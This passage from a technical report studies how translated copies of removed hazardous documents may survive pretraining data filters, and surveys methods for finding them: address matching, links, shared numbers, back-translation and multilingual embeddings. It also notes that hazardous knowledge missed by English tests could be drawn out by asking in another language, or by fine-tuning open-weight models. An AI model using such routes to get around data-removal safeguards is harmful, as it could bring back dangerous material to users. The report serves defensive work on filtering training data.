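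*Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to the case of scientific papers. The researchers further trained a bilingual model with 13 billion parameters on either English or Japanese biomedical text, mainly abstracts of research papers. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions about facts in the abstracts, worded differently from the original sentences. Training on English raised accuracy on the English questions by 22.1 points, while training on Japanese raised it by 3.1 points, about 14% as much. On the Japanese questions, training on English produced about 19% of the gain from training on Japanese.

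The low figures partly reflect forgetting. As the model learned new facts from the Japanese text, it lost the ability to answer some English questions it had previously got right. Adding medical translation exercises improved transfer from English to Japanese by only about 3 points.

Other results suggest more transfer between languages. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes models that learned from the German text of Germany's traffic regulations. Five of them improved on English questions about the rules, and the best model's F1 score rose from 0.338 to 0.837. However, the part of each model that chose the answer had been trained on other English questions about the same regulations, so some of the gain may have come from that training.

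*OWL*, a 2025 study of world literature by Srivastava and colleagues, tested whether models recall memorised text from books across languages. According to Abbas and colleagues, it found that a model can recall English text it has memorised when prompted in another language, including languages with relatively little text online. Famous books are a favourable case for recall, because they and quotations from them probably appear many times in the training data. The study also tested the opposite direction from the one that matters for a translated copy, which a model would learn in another language and recall in English.

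### Script and shared vocabulary

Much of the difficulty seems to arise when two languages use different scripts. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five large models on questions about local knowledge from around the world. The models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question used the same script as the language the knowledge came from. Once the researchers accounted for whether the scripts matched and how well the model read each language, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

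Names cause part of the problem. When the team gave three of the models the main name in its original language, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 on the others. This suggests that translated copies in Spanish or Indonesian are more likely to inform English answers than copies in Arabic or Hindi. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, and some questions may have been harder because their translators spelled a foreign name in an unfamiliar way.

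Gaber and colleagues isolated a possible cause by training a model on two identical copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. The copies had the same grammar and words, but the model did not connect the two tokens for *water*. Learning from one copy did not measurably transfer to the other, even with 7 billion parameters. When the team forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the value of a foreign exposure rose to 82.7%.

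Writing Arabic in Latin letters gave no benefit, but replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent raised the value of an exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model. Sharing tokens that have the same meanings seems to help. Gaber and colleagues tested only Arabic and Russian alongside English. Spanish scientific text shares some such tokens with English, including Latin species names, so 0.9% is probably too low for Spanish.

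Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, offer a broader explanation, based on very small models and artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Models tended to store the languages separately when two conditions held:

- the language was easy to recognise, for example because it had its own script;
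- knowing the language helped to predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often.

Transfer between languages improved when more facts were stated in both, and some facts transferred even when none were. Scientific facts may transfer more easily than local knowledge because they depend less on the language of the text. A person described in a Spanish text is more likely to have been born in Spain, but the stain used in a laboratory test is the same whatever language the protocol is written in. Blum and colleagues didn't test this, and their models learned only simple facts about people's births and deaths.

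By contrast, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model in Arabic improved its performance in Hebrew no more than its starting accuracy in Hebrew would predict, although the two scripts are of the same type. Script similarity did not predict the gains in other languages either. The experiment measured task performance after fine-tuning, which may depend less on script than recall of a particular name or fact does.

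### Asking in the language of the copy

Even when what a model learns from a translated copy transfers poorly into English, a user may still be able to get it by asking in the language of the copy. Zhao and colleagues found that training on Japanese text raised accuracy by 30.2 points on Japanese questions that closely followed the original text, and by 18.9 points on reworded ones. The model had learned the facts but mostly failed to give them when asked in English.

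Further training can make such knowledge a little easier to reach from another language. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples that showed how to identify the name a translated question refers to. The examples were not meant to add knowledge, but accuracy rose modestly, mostly on questions where the two languages use different scripts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could try the same training.

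These results also limit what a developer can conclude from an English test of hazardous knowledge. A model trained on a multilingual corpus could score near chance on WMDP-Bio in English and still answer the same questions correctly in Japanese. To rule this out, the developer would have to run the test in every language that makes up a substantial part of the corpus.

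## Finding copies by web addresses, numbers and identifiers

Testing a finished model in every language can reveal hazardous knowledge only after the developer has paid for the training. Searching the corpus for translated copies before training could reveal the problem earlier. The searches that need the least computation compare features that often stay the same across language versions, such as a page's address, links and numbers, without translating the text. Most of these methods come from research on finding parallel text to train machine translation systems. No published study appears to have tested any of them on removed documents.

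### Pairing pages by address

Many sites keep all the language versions of a page at nearly the same address. *Parallel Strands*, which dates from 1998, gives the example of two pages called program.html, one in a folder named *en* and the other in a folder named *fr*. El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues (2020), in *CCAligned*, applied the idea to 68 snapshots of Common Crawl:

1. Keep one capture of each address, the one with the most text. This reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion.
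2. Identify the language of each page with a classifier.
3. Strip language codes and names, such as *en-gb*, *arabic* or *lang=fr*, from the addresses.
4. Pair two pages if their stripped addresses are identical. Only one of the two needs to have had a code.
5. Discard the pair if a code in an address disagrees with the language that the classifier found on the page.

This produced 392 million pairs, of which 100 million include English. The rest join two other languages, such as Arabic and French.

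To measure precision, the team asked people fluent in both languages to compare 180 pairs, 30 for each of six languages paired with English. The majority verdict was favourable for 84.4% of the pairs. Some had failed only because a page had changed since the crawl, or because one version was much shorter but had the same message. After a second round of judgments on these cases, precision was 94.5%. Each pair came from a different site, so a huge site with badly matched pages counted no more than a small one. Precision over all 392 million pairs could therefore be different.

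El-Kishky and colleagues describe their rule as a "high-precision, low recall heuristic". To see why recall is low, suppose a developer has removed an English page at `labnotes.example/en/gram-stain`. Without its language code, the address becomes `labnotes.example/gram-stain`.

| Address of the translation | Address without its code | Match with the removed page |
|---|---|---|
| `labnotes.example/es/gram-stain` | `labnotes.example/gram-stain` | Yes |
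| `fr.labnotes.example/gram-stain` | `labnotes.example/gram-stain` | Yes |
| `labnotes.example/gram-stain?lang=id` | `labnotes.example/gram-stain` | Yes |
| `labnotes.example/es/tincion-de-gram` | `labnotes.example/tincion-de-gram` | No, because the site translated the page's name |
| `labnotes.example/cesky/gram-stain` | `labnotes.example/cesky/gram-stain` | No, unless the list of codes includes *cesky* |
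| `protocolos.example/es/gram-stain` | `protocolos.example/gram-stain` | No, because it is on another site |

A longer list of codes would solve the Czech case but not the last one, which is typical of plagiarised papers and reposts.

### How much the address rule misses

In 2016, 11 research groups competed to find English and French versions of the same page on 203 websites. *Findings of the WMT 2016 Bilingual Document Alignment Shared Task* (Buck and Koehn, 2016) reports that a simple rule based on web addresses found 59.8% of the 2,402 known pairs, and the best system found 95.0%. The organisers considered only pairs within a single site, so they did not count even a match between siemens.de and siemens.com. The 59.8% therefore measures the rule's recall for language versions on one site, and its recall for copies anywhere on the web must be lower.

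The rule did far worse on a newer test. *Smart bilingual focused crawling of parallel documents* (García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez, 2026) applied the rule to ten more languages paired with English, including Turkish, Bulgarian and Maltese. Across all 11 language pairs, it found only 12.8% of the true matches. About 60% of the matching addresses in the English-French data differed only in their language codes, compared with 10% to 15% in the other languages. García-Romero and colleagues suspect that the 2016 organisers happened to favour sites that use codes. If so, the lower figure is more typical. However, software produced most of the reference pairs in the newer test, and some of them may be wrong.

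Precision was also lower, at 64%, partly because a language code can have another meaning, as when *isl*, the code for Icelandic, stands for *island*. This test applied the rule to addresses alone, whereas El-Kishky and colleagues also checked the language of each page, which should catch many such mistakes. The test also included false pairs that the team had deliberately made to look alike.

A trained model can recover many of the missing pairs. García-Romero and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to predict from two web addresses whether the pages are translations of each other. The model found 61.8% of the matches with a precision of 76%. Unlike the simple rule, it can recognise a translated page name. For example, it gave a 98% probability to a pair with an English page called *culture* and a Spanish page called *cultura*.

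The address rule can miss most of a language's parallel text when sites use unusual language codes. Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *CDA*, compared the rule with a method that matches the pages' content. Content matching produced about seven times as much parallel text for Czech, and they traced the difference to codes missing from the rule's list, such as *ces* and *cesky*.

A developer looking for copies of removed documents has a smaller task than these teams, who wanted every pair on the web. The developer could strip the language codes from the addresses of the removed pages, do the same for every address in the corpus, and look for matches. This takes little work because corpora such as FineWeb-Edu already store each page's address.

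A searcher could also predict the addresses of translations. To collect English-Thai text, *scb-mt-en-th-2020* (2020) took about 12.8 million addresses from an existing collection of parallel text and replaced the codes for languages such as German and Spanish with Thai ones. It then checked whether pages existed at the new addresses, and found 1,047 sites with both English and Thai content. Crawling these sites and pairing pages whose addresses differed in only one part gave 23,528 pairs. The same substitution would work for a removed page, though nobody seems to have tried it.

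### Links between language versions

Some pages list the addresses of their translations, usually in hreflang tags. A developer can use these tags to find a translation even if it has a different page name or is on another domain.

Papavassiliou, Prokopidis and Piperidis (2016), in *The ILSP/ARC submission to the WMT 2016 Bilingual Document Alignment Shared Task*, used such links as the first step of a system that needs no dictionaries or translation software. Once a step had paired a page, later steps ignored it. The system found 2,040 of the 2,402 known pairs, a recall of 84.9%:

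| Method | Correct pairs found | Share of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Links between versions | 180 | 8.8% |
| Address patterns | 987 | 48.4% |
| Shared images or similar numbers | 791 | 38.8% |
| Similar page structure | 82 | 4.0% |

The system tried links first, but they contributed little, so most of these sites probably didn't declare their translations in a form it could read. A larger share of sites may do so now. Reddit's automatic translations are a recent example of copies that a developer could trace through such links.

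Researchers still build collections from links. For the dataset in *SwissGov-RSD*, released in December 2025, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) crawled the Swiss government's websites in English and kept pages that linked to German, French and Italian versions. They collected 224 documents in all four languages. Human annotators marked every difference in meaning between the English and the other versions, and these differences covered about 10% to 17% of the words.

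Some language versions of a page differ by whole paragraphs. For example, one German page explains how smartphones send their location during emergency calls, but the English version leaves this out. A developer who follows links from removed English pages to their other language versions would therefore delete some versions that lack the hazardous passage. It is worse when the passage appears only in the German version, because the filter then keeps the English page and the developer never follows its link to the German one.

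Google ignores hreflang tags unless both pages point to each other, so that a stranger can't present their page as a version of someone else's. A developer tracing copies would want to find such pages, so they should accept one-way tags too. They would also need the raw pages from Common Crawl, because text extraction normally discards the tags.

Publishers sometimes connect translations of a page with a shared identifier instead of a link. *A High-Quality Multilingual Dataset for Structured Documentation Translation* (2020) describes online software manuals in which each page has the same file name in every language. Matching the names gave more than 7,000 pairs of pages for each language pair. Matching by file name is about as reliable as using the stored codes in MultiSynt/MT, but it works only if the publisher keeps the names consistent.

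### Numbers, images and names

When links and addresses fail, content that needs no translation can still help match pages. Papavassiliou and colleagues compared the remaining pages of each site by their numbers and image file names. Two pages matched if they had similar lengths and paragraph counts, and if their image file names, their digit sequences or both were similar enough.

This step found 791 correct pairs that earlier steps had missed. The results don't separate images from numbers, so it is unclear how well numbers would work alone. The competition measured only recall. The system proposed about 288,000 pairs, and nobody checked how many of those outside the known set were correct.

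An older system used numbers and names to check matches that it had found in another way. Lande and Zhygalo (2008), in *About the creation of a parallel bilingual corpora of web-publications*, searched three months of online news for articles that appeared in both Russian and Ukrainian. Their program picked 12 key nouns from each article and translated them with a dictionary. It treated two articles as a possible match if at least five key nouns from one were among the other's 12. The pair then had to pass further checks:

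- the total number of words could differ by at most 10%;
- the number of capitalised words, not counting those at the start of a line, could differ by at most three;
- the count of numbers could differ by at most two;
- the numbers found could differ by at most 15%.

This produced a parallel corpus of 29,884 documents from 3.1 million Russian and 425,000 Ukrainian articles. Experts estimated its accuracy at 98%. Lande and Zhygalo report neither recall nor results without the extra checks, so the checks' contribution is unknown.

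They allowed for three extra capitalised words because a copy might name a different news source. This suggests they expected copies on other sites, which the address rule can't find. But the method still needs a dictionary for each pair of languages, and the length limit would exclude a translation of only part of an article.

### Matching a protocol by its numbers

Laboratory protocols may suit this kind of matching better than news because they contain many exact quantities and often list catalogue numbers for the products used. Research papers also have reference lists and DOIs, permanent codes that identify publications. Translation software usually leaves these unchanged. MinHash gives them little weight because they make up a small part of the text, but a search could ignore the words and compare only the numbers and codes.

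There appears to be no published test of this method on translated protocols, so this example is only an illustration. An invented English worksheet on extracting DNA from strawberries contains six numbers (5, 10, 15, 60, 95 and 2.5), the catalogue number K-48217 and one DOI. A developer compares these eight items with those on three Spanish pages, first by Jaccard similarity and then by a score that gives more weight to rare items.

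| Spanish page | Numbers and codes on the page | Shared items | Jaccard similarity | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | 5, 10, 15, 60, 95, "2,5", K-48217, the DOI | 7 | 0.78 | 13.5 |
| Yoghurt recipe | 5, 10, 15, 60, 95, 200 | 5 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Translation of the main steps only | 5, 10, 15, 60 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.2 |

The full translation matched on seven of the eight items, missing only 2.5 because Spanish uses a decimal comma (2,5). A program can convert decimal commas, and the digits used in some Arabic and Hindi text, before comparing the texts. Numbers written as words and temperatures converted from Fahrenheit are harder to handle.

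The yoghurt recipe has a higher Jaccard similarity to the worksheet than the partial translation does, so any threshold low enough to catch the partial translation would also catch the recipe.

Such false matches would be very common in a large corpus. Suppose half of all pages contain the number 5, half contain 10, a quarter contain 15, a tenth contain 60 and a twentieth contain 95. If the numbers occur independently, the share of pages with all five is:

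1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/3,200

In a corpus of 5 billion documents, the size of FineWeb2, that is about 1.6 million pages. The actual count could be higher because recipes and protocols tend to use the same round numbers.

The rarity score reduces this problem. Each shared item adds log₁₀(1/p) to the score, where p is the share of pages that contain it. The number 5 adds only 0.3. If the catalogue number and the DOI each appear on one page in 100,000, each adds 5, so the full translation scores far higher than the recipe. Papavassiliou and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea for images, ignoring any image that appeared on more than 10% of a site's pages.

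Weighting doesn't help with the partial translation, which shares only common numbers with the original and still scores below the recipe. A developer could also check the order of the numbers, as Papavassiliou and colleagues did, but four round numbers in the same order are still weak evidence.

A rare code can also mislead, because a paper's DOI appears both on its translations and in papers that cite it. Several shared references are better evidence than one, although two papers by the same team may cite much of the same work. A match on DOIs or catalogue numbers is therefore a better reason to examine a page than to delete it. Searching for these identifiers would also miss a forum post that explains a procedure from a removed document in Spanish, rounds the quantities and cites nothing.

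## Finding copies by translating everything into English

A translated protocol with no citations and only round quantities can still be compared with the original by its wording. If software translates it back into English, much of that wording should match, whatever language the copy was in and wherever it was published.

The back-translated text won't match the original exactly, so MinHash would still usually miss the copy. If the Spanish sentence about the museum comes back as "The museum opens at nine in the morning and shuts at five in the evening", only two words differ from the original. But the two versions share 5 of their 17 distinct five-word sequences, a similarity of 0.29, and with FineWeb's settings the chance of a match is about 0.08%. A search of back-translated text has to accept much weaker overlap than those settings do.

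### Google's 2010 system

Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues (2010), in *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation*, built such a search at Google and described it as "cross-language near-duplicate detection". They wanted parallel text for training translation software. The system works as follows:

1. Translate every page into English with existing software.
2. List the five-word sequences on each page, and build an index of the pages that contain each sequence.
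3. Drop any sequence that occurs on only one page, only on pages from one original language, or on more than 50 pages.
4. Treat two pages as a possible match if they share a remaining sequence and were written in different languages.
5. Score each possible match by the two-word sequences that the pages share, with more weight for rare ones.
6. Discard pairs that score below a threshold. Keep the others only if each page is the other's best match in its language.

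Rare words, such as the names of reagents, are the best guide to what a page contains, but translation software in 2010 handled them worst. Five common words in a row can be just as distinctive. In a small trial, using five-word instead of two-word sequences to find possible matches cut comparisons 42-fold and lowered F1 by only 0.01.

The scoring step uses the same kind of rarity weight as the strawberry example. If the two-word sequence f occurs on n(f) of the N pages in the collection, its weight is:

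w(f) = log(N / n(f))

The score of two pages, d and e, is:

score(d, e) = (sum of w(f)² over the sequences in both) / √[(sum of w(f)² over d) × (sum of w(f)² over e)]

This is a form of cosine similarity, which is 1 for pages with the same sequences and 0 for pages with none in common. If every sequence had equal weight, two pages that had 1,000 sequences each and shared 100 would score 0.1. The two museum sentences have 13 distinct two-word sequences each and share 10, so with equal weights they would score 0.77.

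### Why the cost grows only in proportion to the corpus

Comparing every pair among 2.5 billion pages would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. The index avoids most of them, but very common sequences would still produce too many pairs to compare. A sequence on n pages produces up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 pages and about 500 billion for a line from a cookie notice on a million pages.

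Dropping common sequences removes this problem. If each page has m usable sequences on average, and each sequence occurs on at most c pages, the number of pairs is at most:

N × m × c

Neither m nor c has to grow with the collection, so doubling the number of pages at most doubles the number of comparisons, whereas without the limit the comparisons could quadruple. The limit also discards little, because only about 0.8% of distinct five-word sequences occurred on more than 50 pages.

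Uszkoreit and colleagues ran the system on 2.5 billion web pages in Czech, English, French, German, Hungarian and Spanish. It made about 50 billion comparisons, or 20 per page. Extracting the sequences, scoring the pairs and filtering them took less than 24 hours on 2,000 processors. That does not include the computing time for translating the pages, which the team did not report.

### Recall on the full web

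To measure recall, the team used 7,286 pairs of pages from america.gov, a US government website that linked its articles to their translations. They ran the search first on these pages alone and then on the whole web collection.

| Score threshold | Precision, reference pages alone | Recall, reference pages alone | Precision, full web | Recall, full web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92% | 91% | 88% | 68% |
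| 0.10 | 97% | 91% | 93% | 65% |
| 0.16 | 99% | 89% | 97% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 99% | 83% | 97% | 38% |

At a threshold of 0.10, which gave the best F1, recall fell from 91% to 65%. One cause is that more sequences exceed the 50-page limit as a collection grows, so a short page may have no usable sequence in common with its translation.

The team found that the mutual-match rule did more damage. Suppose an English page has two Spanish translations, which score 0.60 and 0.55 against it. The first is the English page's best Spanish match, so the rule discards the second. If another site has a slightly edited version of the English page that scores 0.61 against the first translation, that translation pairs with the edited version, and the original English page has no Spanish partner. According to Uszkoreit and colleagues, this affected news articles in particular, because sites often publish several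 versions of the same story.

The table fits this explanation. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.06 raised recall by only 3 points, so low scores were not the main reason for the missing pairs.

The precision figures may be slightly too low for a removal search. The team counted a pair as wrong if it joined a reference page to any page outside the known translations, but some of those pages could have been real copies on other sites.

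### Why the threshold has to be low

Ture, Elsayed and Lin (2011), in *No Free Lunch*, tested how similar true translations look once both versions are in English. They took 505 matching passages from the German and English proceedings of the European Parliament, each ten sentences long, and translated the German ones with Google Translate. When they compared the words in each pair, the similarities were "surprisingly low".

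Searches within one language often use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 or more. Ture and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, and Google used 0.10. These two scores are not directly comparable because Ture and colleagues compared single words, while Google compared two-word sequences, so a translator who changes one word changes two of the sequences being compared.

Low thresholds also make shortcuts less reliable. To match 1.47 million German Wikipedia articles with 3.44 million English ones, Ture and colleagues reduced each article to a 1,000-bit signature. Similarity estimates from the signatures were off by about 0.04 on average, which hardly matters at a threshold of 0.9 but is 13% of a threshold of 0.3. Even when the team compared a sample of German signatures with every English one, they found only 76% of the pairs whose full word lists scored above 0.3.

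They also tried comparing only signatures that ended up near each other after sorting. In the runs they timed, this found from 9% of the pairs with 2% of the comparisons to 66% with 25%. Comparing every signature with every other took less computation if they wanted to find almost all the pairs detectable from the signatures.

The method had trouble with highly technical articles, such as one on dye penetrant testing, a way of finding cracks in materials. To save computing time, the team used a table of likely word translations instead of translating the Wikipedia articles in full. The table was learned from parliamentary speeches, where such technical terms are rare. Current translation software handles far more technical vocabulary, but removed documents are likely to be technical, so a developer should measure recall on technical text.

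### A search designed for removal

A project that collects parallel text can discard most of it. *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext* (2024) reports that ParaCrawl's raw English-German file has nearly 10 billion lines and the cleaned release has about 278 million, less than 3% as many. Dropping a good translation matters more in a developer's removal search, where it leaves a hazardous document in the corpus, than in a parallel-text project, where it removes one training example among millions.

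The simplest change the developer could make to Google's system is to drop the mutual-match rule and keep every page that scores above the threshold against a removed document. The system would then find both Spanish translations in the example above. Recall should rise and precision should fall, but Uszkoreit and colleagues did not report results without the rule, so the size of either change is unknown.

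The developer could also relax the 50-page limit, because only pairs that include a removed document matter. If a sequence occurs in one removed document and on a million other pages, the search makes a million comparisons instead of 500 billion.

The developer could skip the index if the set of removed documents were small enough. Comparing 100,000 documents with the 5 billion in FineWeb2 takes 500 trillion comparisons. Ture and colleagues needed about 450 nanoseconds to compare two full word lists. At that speed, the job would take 62,500 processor-hours, or about 31 hours on 2,000 processors. For 13 million removed documents, it would take almost six months on the same processors, so the developer would need an index.

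Partial copies need a different change. Suppose someone translates a passage from a removed paper and includes it in a longer Spanish page. The paper has 1,000 two-word sequences, the passage has 100 and the Spanish page, once in English, has 2,000. If half of the passage's sequences survive translation and all sequences have equal weight, the score is:

50 / √(1,000 × 2,000) = 0.035

This is well below Google's threshold. If the developer instead cuts documents into pieces of about 100 sequences, the two matching pieces could score as high as 0.5. But the search would have many more pieces to compare, and some passages would be split between two pieces and score lower.

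Nobody appears to have tested a removal search of this kind, so Google's 65% is the best available starting point. That figure applies to complete translations from a single well-organised site.

### DocHPLT

*DocHPLT* (O'Brien, Malik and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same basic idea to many more languages. It matched English web documents from HPLT 2.0 with documents in 50 other languages, producing 124 million pairs from 47.5 million English documents and 40.3 million in other languages.

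*A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) describes how HPLT used a modified version of ParaCrawl's software for its first release. The software matches documents first and then sentences within them. To match documents, it translates the non-English sentences into English and compares the documents by TF-IDF, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. ParaCrawl took its matching method from Buck and Koehn, according to *Exploiting Sentence Order in Document Alignment* (2020).

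DocHPLT does not report recall for matching documents. The nearest figure comes from the 2016 contest to pair English and French pages, where Buck and Koehn's method found 93.7% of the known pairs, according to Vu and Moschitti. It found 90.3% without translating the French, perhaps because English and French share much of their vocabulary. Recall across the whole web would probably be lower, as it was for Google.

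O'Brien, Malik and colleagues report the alignment density of the paired documents, which is the number of matched sentence pairs divided by the number of sentences in the longer document. It averaged 0.45 for Afrikaans and 0.15 for Marathi. Many of the pairs must therefore be partial translations, or pages that only share some standard phrases.

The team suggests that a density of exactly 1 could indicate machine translation, because software often translates one sentence at a time. A developer looking for complete machine-translated copies could start with those pairs. The team dropped pairs with a density below 0.3 when choosing documents for training translation models, but a removal search could not safely do the same, because a long page with one translated passage would have a low density. Density was also not consistently related to automatic scores of translation quality, so it is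 only a rough guide.

In some respects, DocHPLT is more useful for removal than most collections of parallel text. The team kept near-duplicates and copies of the same text at different web addresses. There are about three pairs for every non-English document, so the matching did not limit each document to one partner. If a removed page is among the 47.5 million English documents, a developer can look up its known translations without translating anything.

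### Running the hazard filter on the translations

Once a whole corpus is in English, a developer could skip the search for copies and run the English hazard filter on the translations. Unlike a search for copies, this would also catch hazardous documents originally written in Spanish or Chinese, and translations of English documents that the developer never collected.

The approach depends on the translation software restoring the English terms on the filter's list. In the earlier example, the list included *crystal violet*, *safranin* and *peptidoglycan*. The Spanish *cristal violeta* might come back as "violet crystal", which would not match. *Safranina* and *peptidoglicano* should come back correctly, so the page would still have the two terms it needs to reach the classifier. A page with only two listed terms would escape the filter if the software changed either of them. A search for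 copies is less affected by such changes because it also compares the rest of the wording.

Anthropic's prompted classifier seems to have done worse when the kind of text changed, and a hazard classifier could likewise do worse on translated English than on ordinary English. No one seems to have measured a hazard filter's recall on pages translated into English. A fairly simple experiment would be to translate the Deep Ignorance test papers into Spanish and back, rerun the filter and compare its recall with the original 98%.

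A developer can run both methods on the same translations. The filter would cover documents with no removed original, and the search would catch copies whose key terms had changed.

### FineTranslations

Hugging Face's FineTranslations is a public corpus with more than 1 trillion tokens of parallel text, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). Hugging Face used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model, to translate FineWeb2 pages from more than 500 languages into English.

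Each entry includes the original text, the English translation and a reference to the Common Crawl source. A developer could run an English hazard filter on the translations, then use the references to delete the flagged originals from a multilingual corpus. Hugging Face screened out some toxic and spam-like text, but InfoQ does not mention a filter for hazardous technical material.

FineTranslations covers only part of FineWeb2, which has roughly 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Hugging Face translated at most 50 billion tokens per language, so the gaps are largest in languages with a lot of text, such as Spanish. The team chose pages with a quality classifier where one was available for the language, and this may again favour clear technical text.

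If FineWeb2 contains a Spanish copy of a removed page, the corpus can bring that page back into English in different words, as Google's translated patents can. Hugging Face found that models trained on the translated English did about as well as models trained on FineWeb, so other developers have a reason to use it. They would need to run their hazard filter on it even if they had already filtered the corpus that contained the original page.

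### What translating a corpus would cost

InfoQ's article gives no cost for FineTranslations. The closest measurements come from MultiSynt/MT, which Idahl and colleagues translated from English. The table applies their translation speeds to FineWeb2's 3 trillion tokens and assumes a price of $2 per hour for one graphics processor (GPU).

| Translation system | Measured speed | GPU-hours for 3 trillion tokens | Cost at $2 an hour |
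|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, small models | 700 million words in 46 to 60 GPU-hours | 138,000 to 180,000 | About $0.3 million |
| Tower+ 9B | 1,000 tokens a second per GPU | 830,000 | $1.7 million |
| Tower+ 72B | 400 tokens a second per GPU | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

These are rough estimates, since the systems ran on different hardware and translation into English may run at a different speed. They may also be too low, because Idahl and colleagues used 3.1 million GPU-hours to produce about 2.2 trillion tokens with the two Tower+ models, nearly four times what the measured speeds imply. Even so, a large developer could afford any of these systems. A commercial service would cost far more. Vu and Moschitti give a January 2021 price of $0.40 for a page of 20,000 characters. If the average FineWeb2 page has 2,400 characters, translating all 5 billion pages would cost about $240 million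 at that price.

The cheapest models may be good enough for finding copies. Uszkoreit and colleagues weakened their Czech-to-English software by training it on as little as 1/32 of the usual data, which lowered its BLEU score on one test from 21.6 to 12.6. They then trained a new Czech-to-English system on the document pairs that the weakened software helped to find. The new system scored 28.8, compared with 29.3 when the pairs came from the full-strength software. But this experiment measured how useful the pairs were for training, so the weaker software may have missed many pairs without much effect on the final score. Running a hazard filter on the translations probably requires better software, because the filter depends on particular terms appearing in the translation.

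A developer who only wants to find copies can avoid most of this computation by translating the removed documents instead, as was suggested earlier for finding plagiarised papers in Arabic. Translating 100,000 papers of 5,000 tokens each into 36 languages would produce 18 billion tokens. At the speed of Tower+ 9B, that would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the time needed to translate all of FineWeb2. However, translation software is less reliable when translating from English than into it, especially for languages with little text. The HPLT team gave this as a reason for translating into English.

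## Finding copies by comparing multilingual embeddings

Multilingual embeddings let a developer compare a Spanish page with an English one without translating either. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and texts with the same meaning should get similar vectors whatever their language. The method can match a copy to its original even if the copy has a different address, no catalogue number and reworded sentences. Its main weakness is that it also tends to match separate texts on the same topic.

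### How an encoder learns to match translations

OmniSONAR, an encoder from Meta, covers more than 4,200 language varieties. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, trained it as follows:

1. Take a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, and train it to translate among 200 languages.
2. Make the encoder squeeze each sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and train a second network to write the translation from that vector alone.
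3. At the same time, adjust the encoder so that each sentence's vector is closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences.
4. Continue with distractors, which differ from the correct translation in one detail.
5. Add thousands of languages by training a copy of the encoder to give each new sentence the vector that the original encoder gives its translation.

Pulling translations together relies on a contrastive loss, an error score that training reduces. Leaving out some refinements, the loss for a sentence x with the translation y is:

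loss = −log [ e^(τ × cos(x, y)) / (e^(τ × cos(x, y)) + sum of e^(τ × cos(x, n))) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, each n is another sentence in the same training batch, and τ is a fixed scaling number. The loss is close to zero when x is much more similar to its translation than to any other sentence in the batch.

A language model wrote the distractors. For a sentence about "a special mission unit", one distractor has "12 special mission units" and another adds the word *not*. Such details matter in a laboratory protocol, where one wrong quantity can ruin the result. In a shortened training run, training with only the contrastive loss gave an error rate of 16.2% on a test with distractors. Adding the translation task reduced this to 9.0%, and training on distractors reduced it to 7.1%.

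### Searching billions of vectors

In the best-known early search of this kind, *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) used an older encoder, LASER, to compare 32.7 billion unique sentences from ten Common Crawl snapshots. They found 4.5 billion matching pairs in 38 languages, 661 million of them with English. Thompson and colleagues took the sentence pairs for their Amazon study from a later version of CCMatrix.

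Matching the Japanese sentences with the Russian ones alone involved about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. The team estimated that this would take more than six months on one machine with eight graphics processors, so they divided the work among many machines. They also used approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without a full comparison of every pair. It takes two shortcuts:

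- Cells. The program divides the vectors into about 65,000 groups of similar ones, and compares a query only with the groups nearest to it.
- Compression. It cuts each vector into 64 pieces and replaces each piece with a short code for the most similar piece in a standard set.

Compression reduced the storage from about 130 terabytes to about 2. But the search can now miss a close neighbour in another group, and the similarities it calculates are slightly wrong.

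### Why a fixed threshold fails

Accepting every pair whose similarity is above a fixed value, such as 0.80, can be unreliable because some kinds of sentence have many close neighbours and others have few. "Rinse the slide with water" resembles thousands of other laboratory instructions, while a sentence about an unusual reagent may resemble almost nothing except its own translation.

The margin score allows for this by dividing the similarity of two sentences by their average similarity to their near neighbours:

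margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [(A(x) + A(y)) / 2]

A(x) is the average similarity between x and the k most similar sentences in the other language, and A(y) is the same for y. Schwenk and colleagues accepted pairs with a margin above 1.06. This table uses invented similarities and k = 4:

| English and Spanish sentences | Similarity | A(x) | A(y) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine instructions from two different protocols | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
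| An unusual sentence and its translation | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| The unusual pair, with four near-identical versions in each language | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 |

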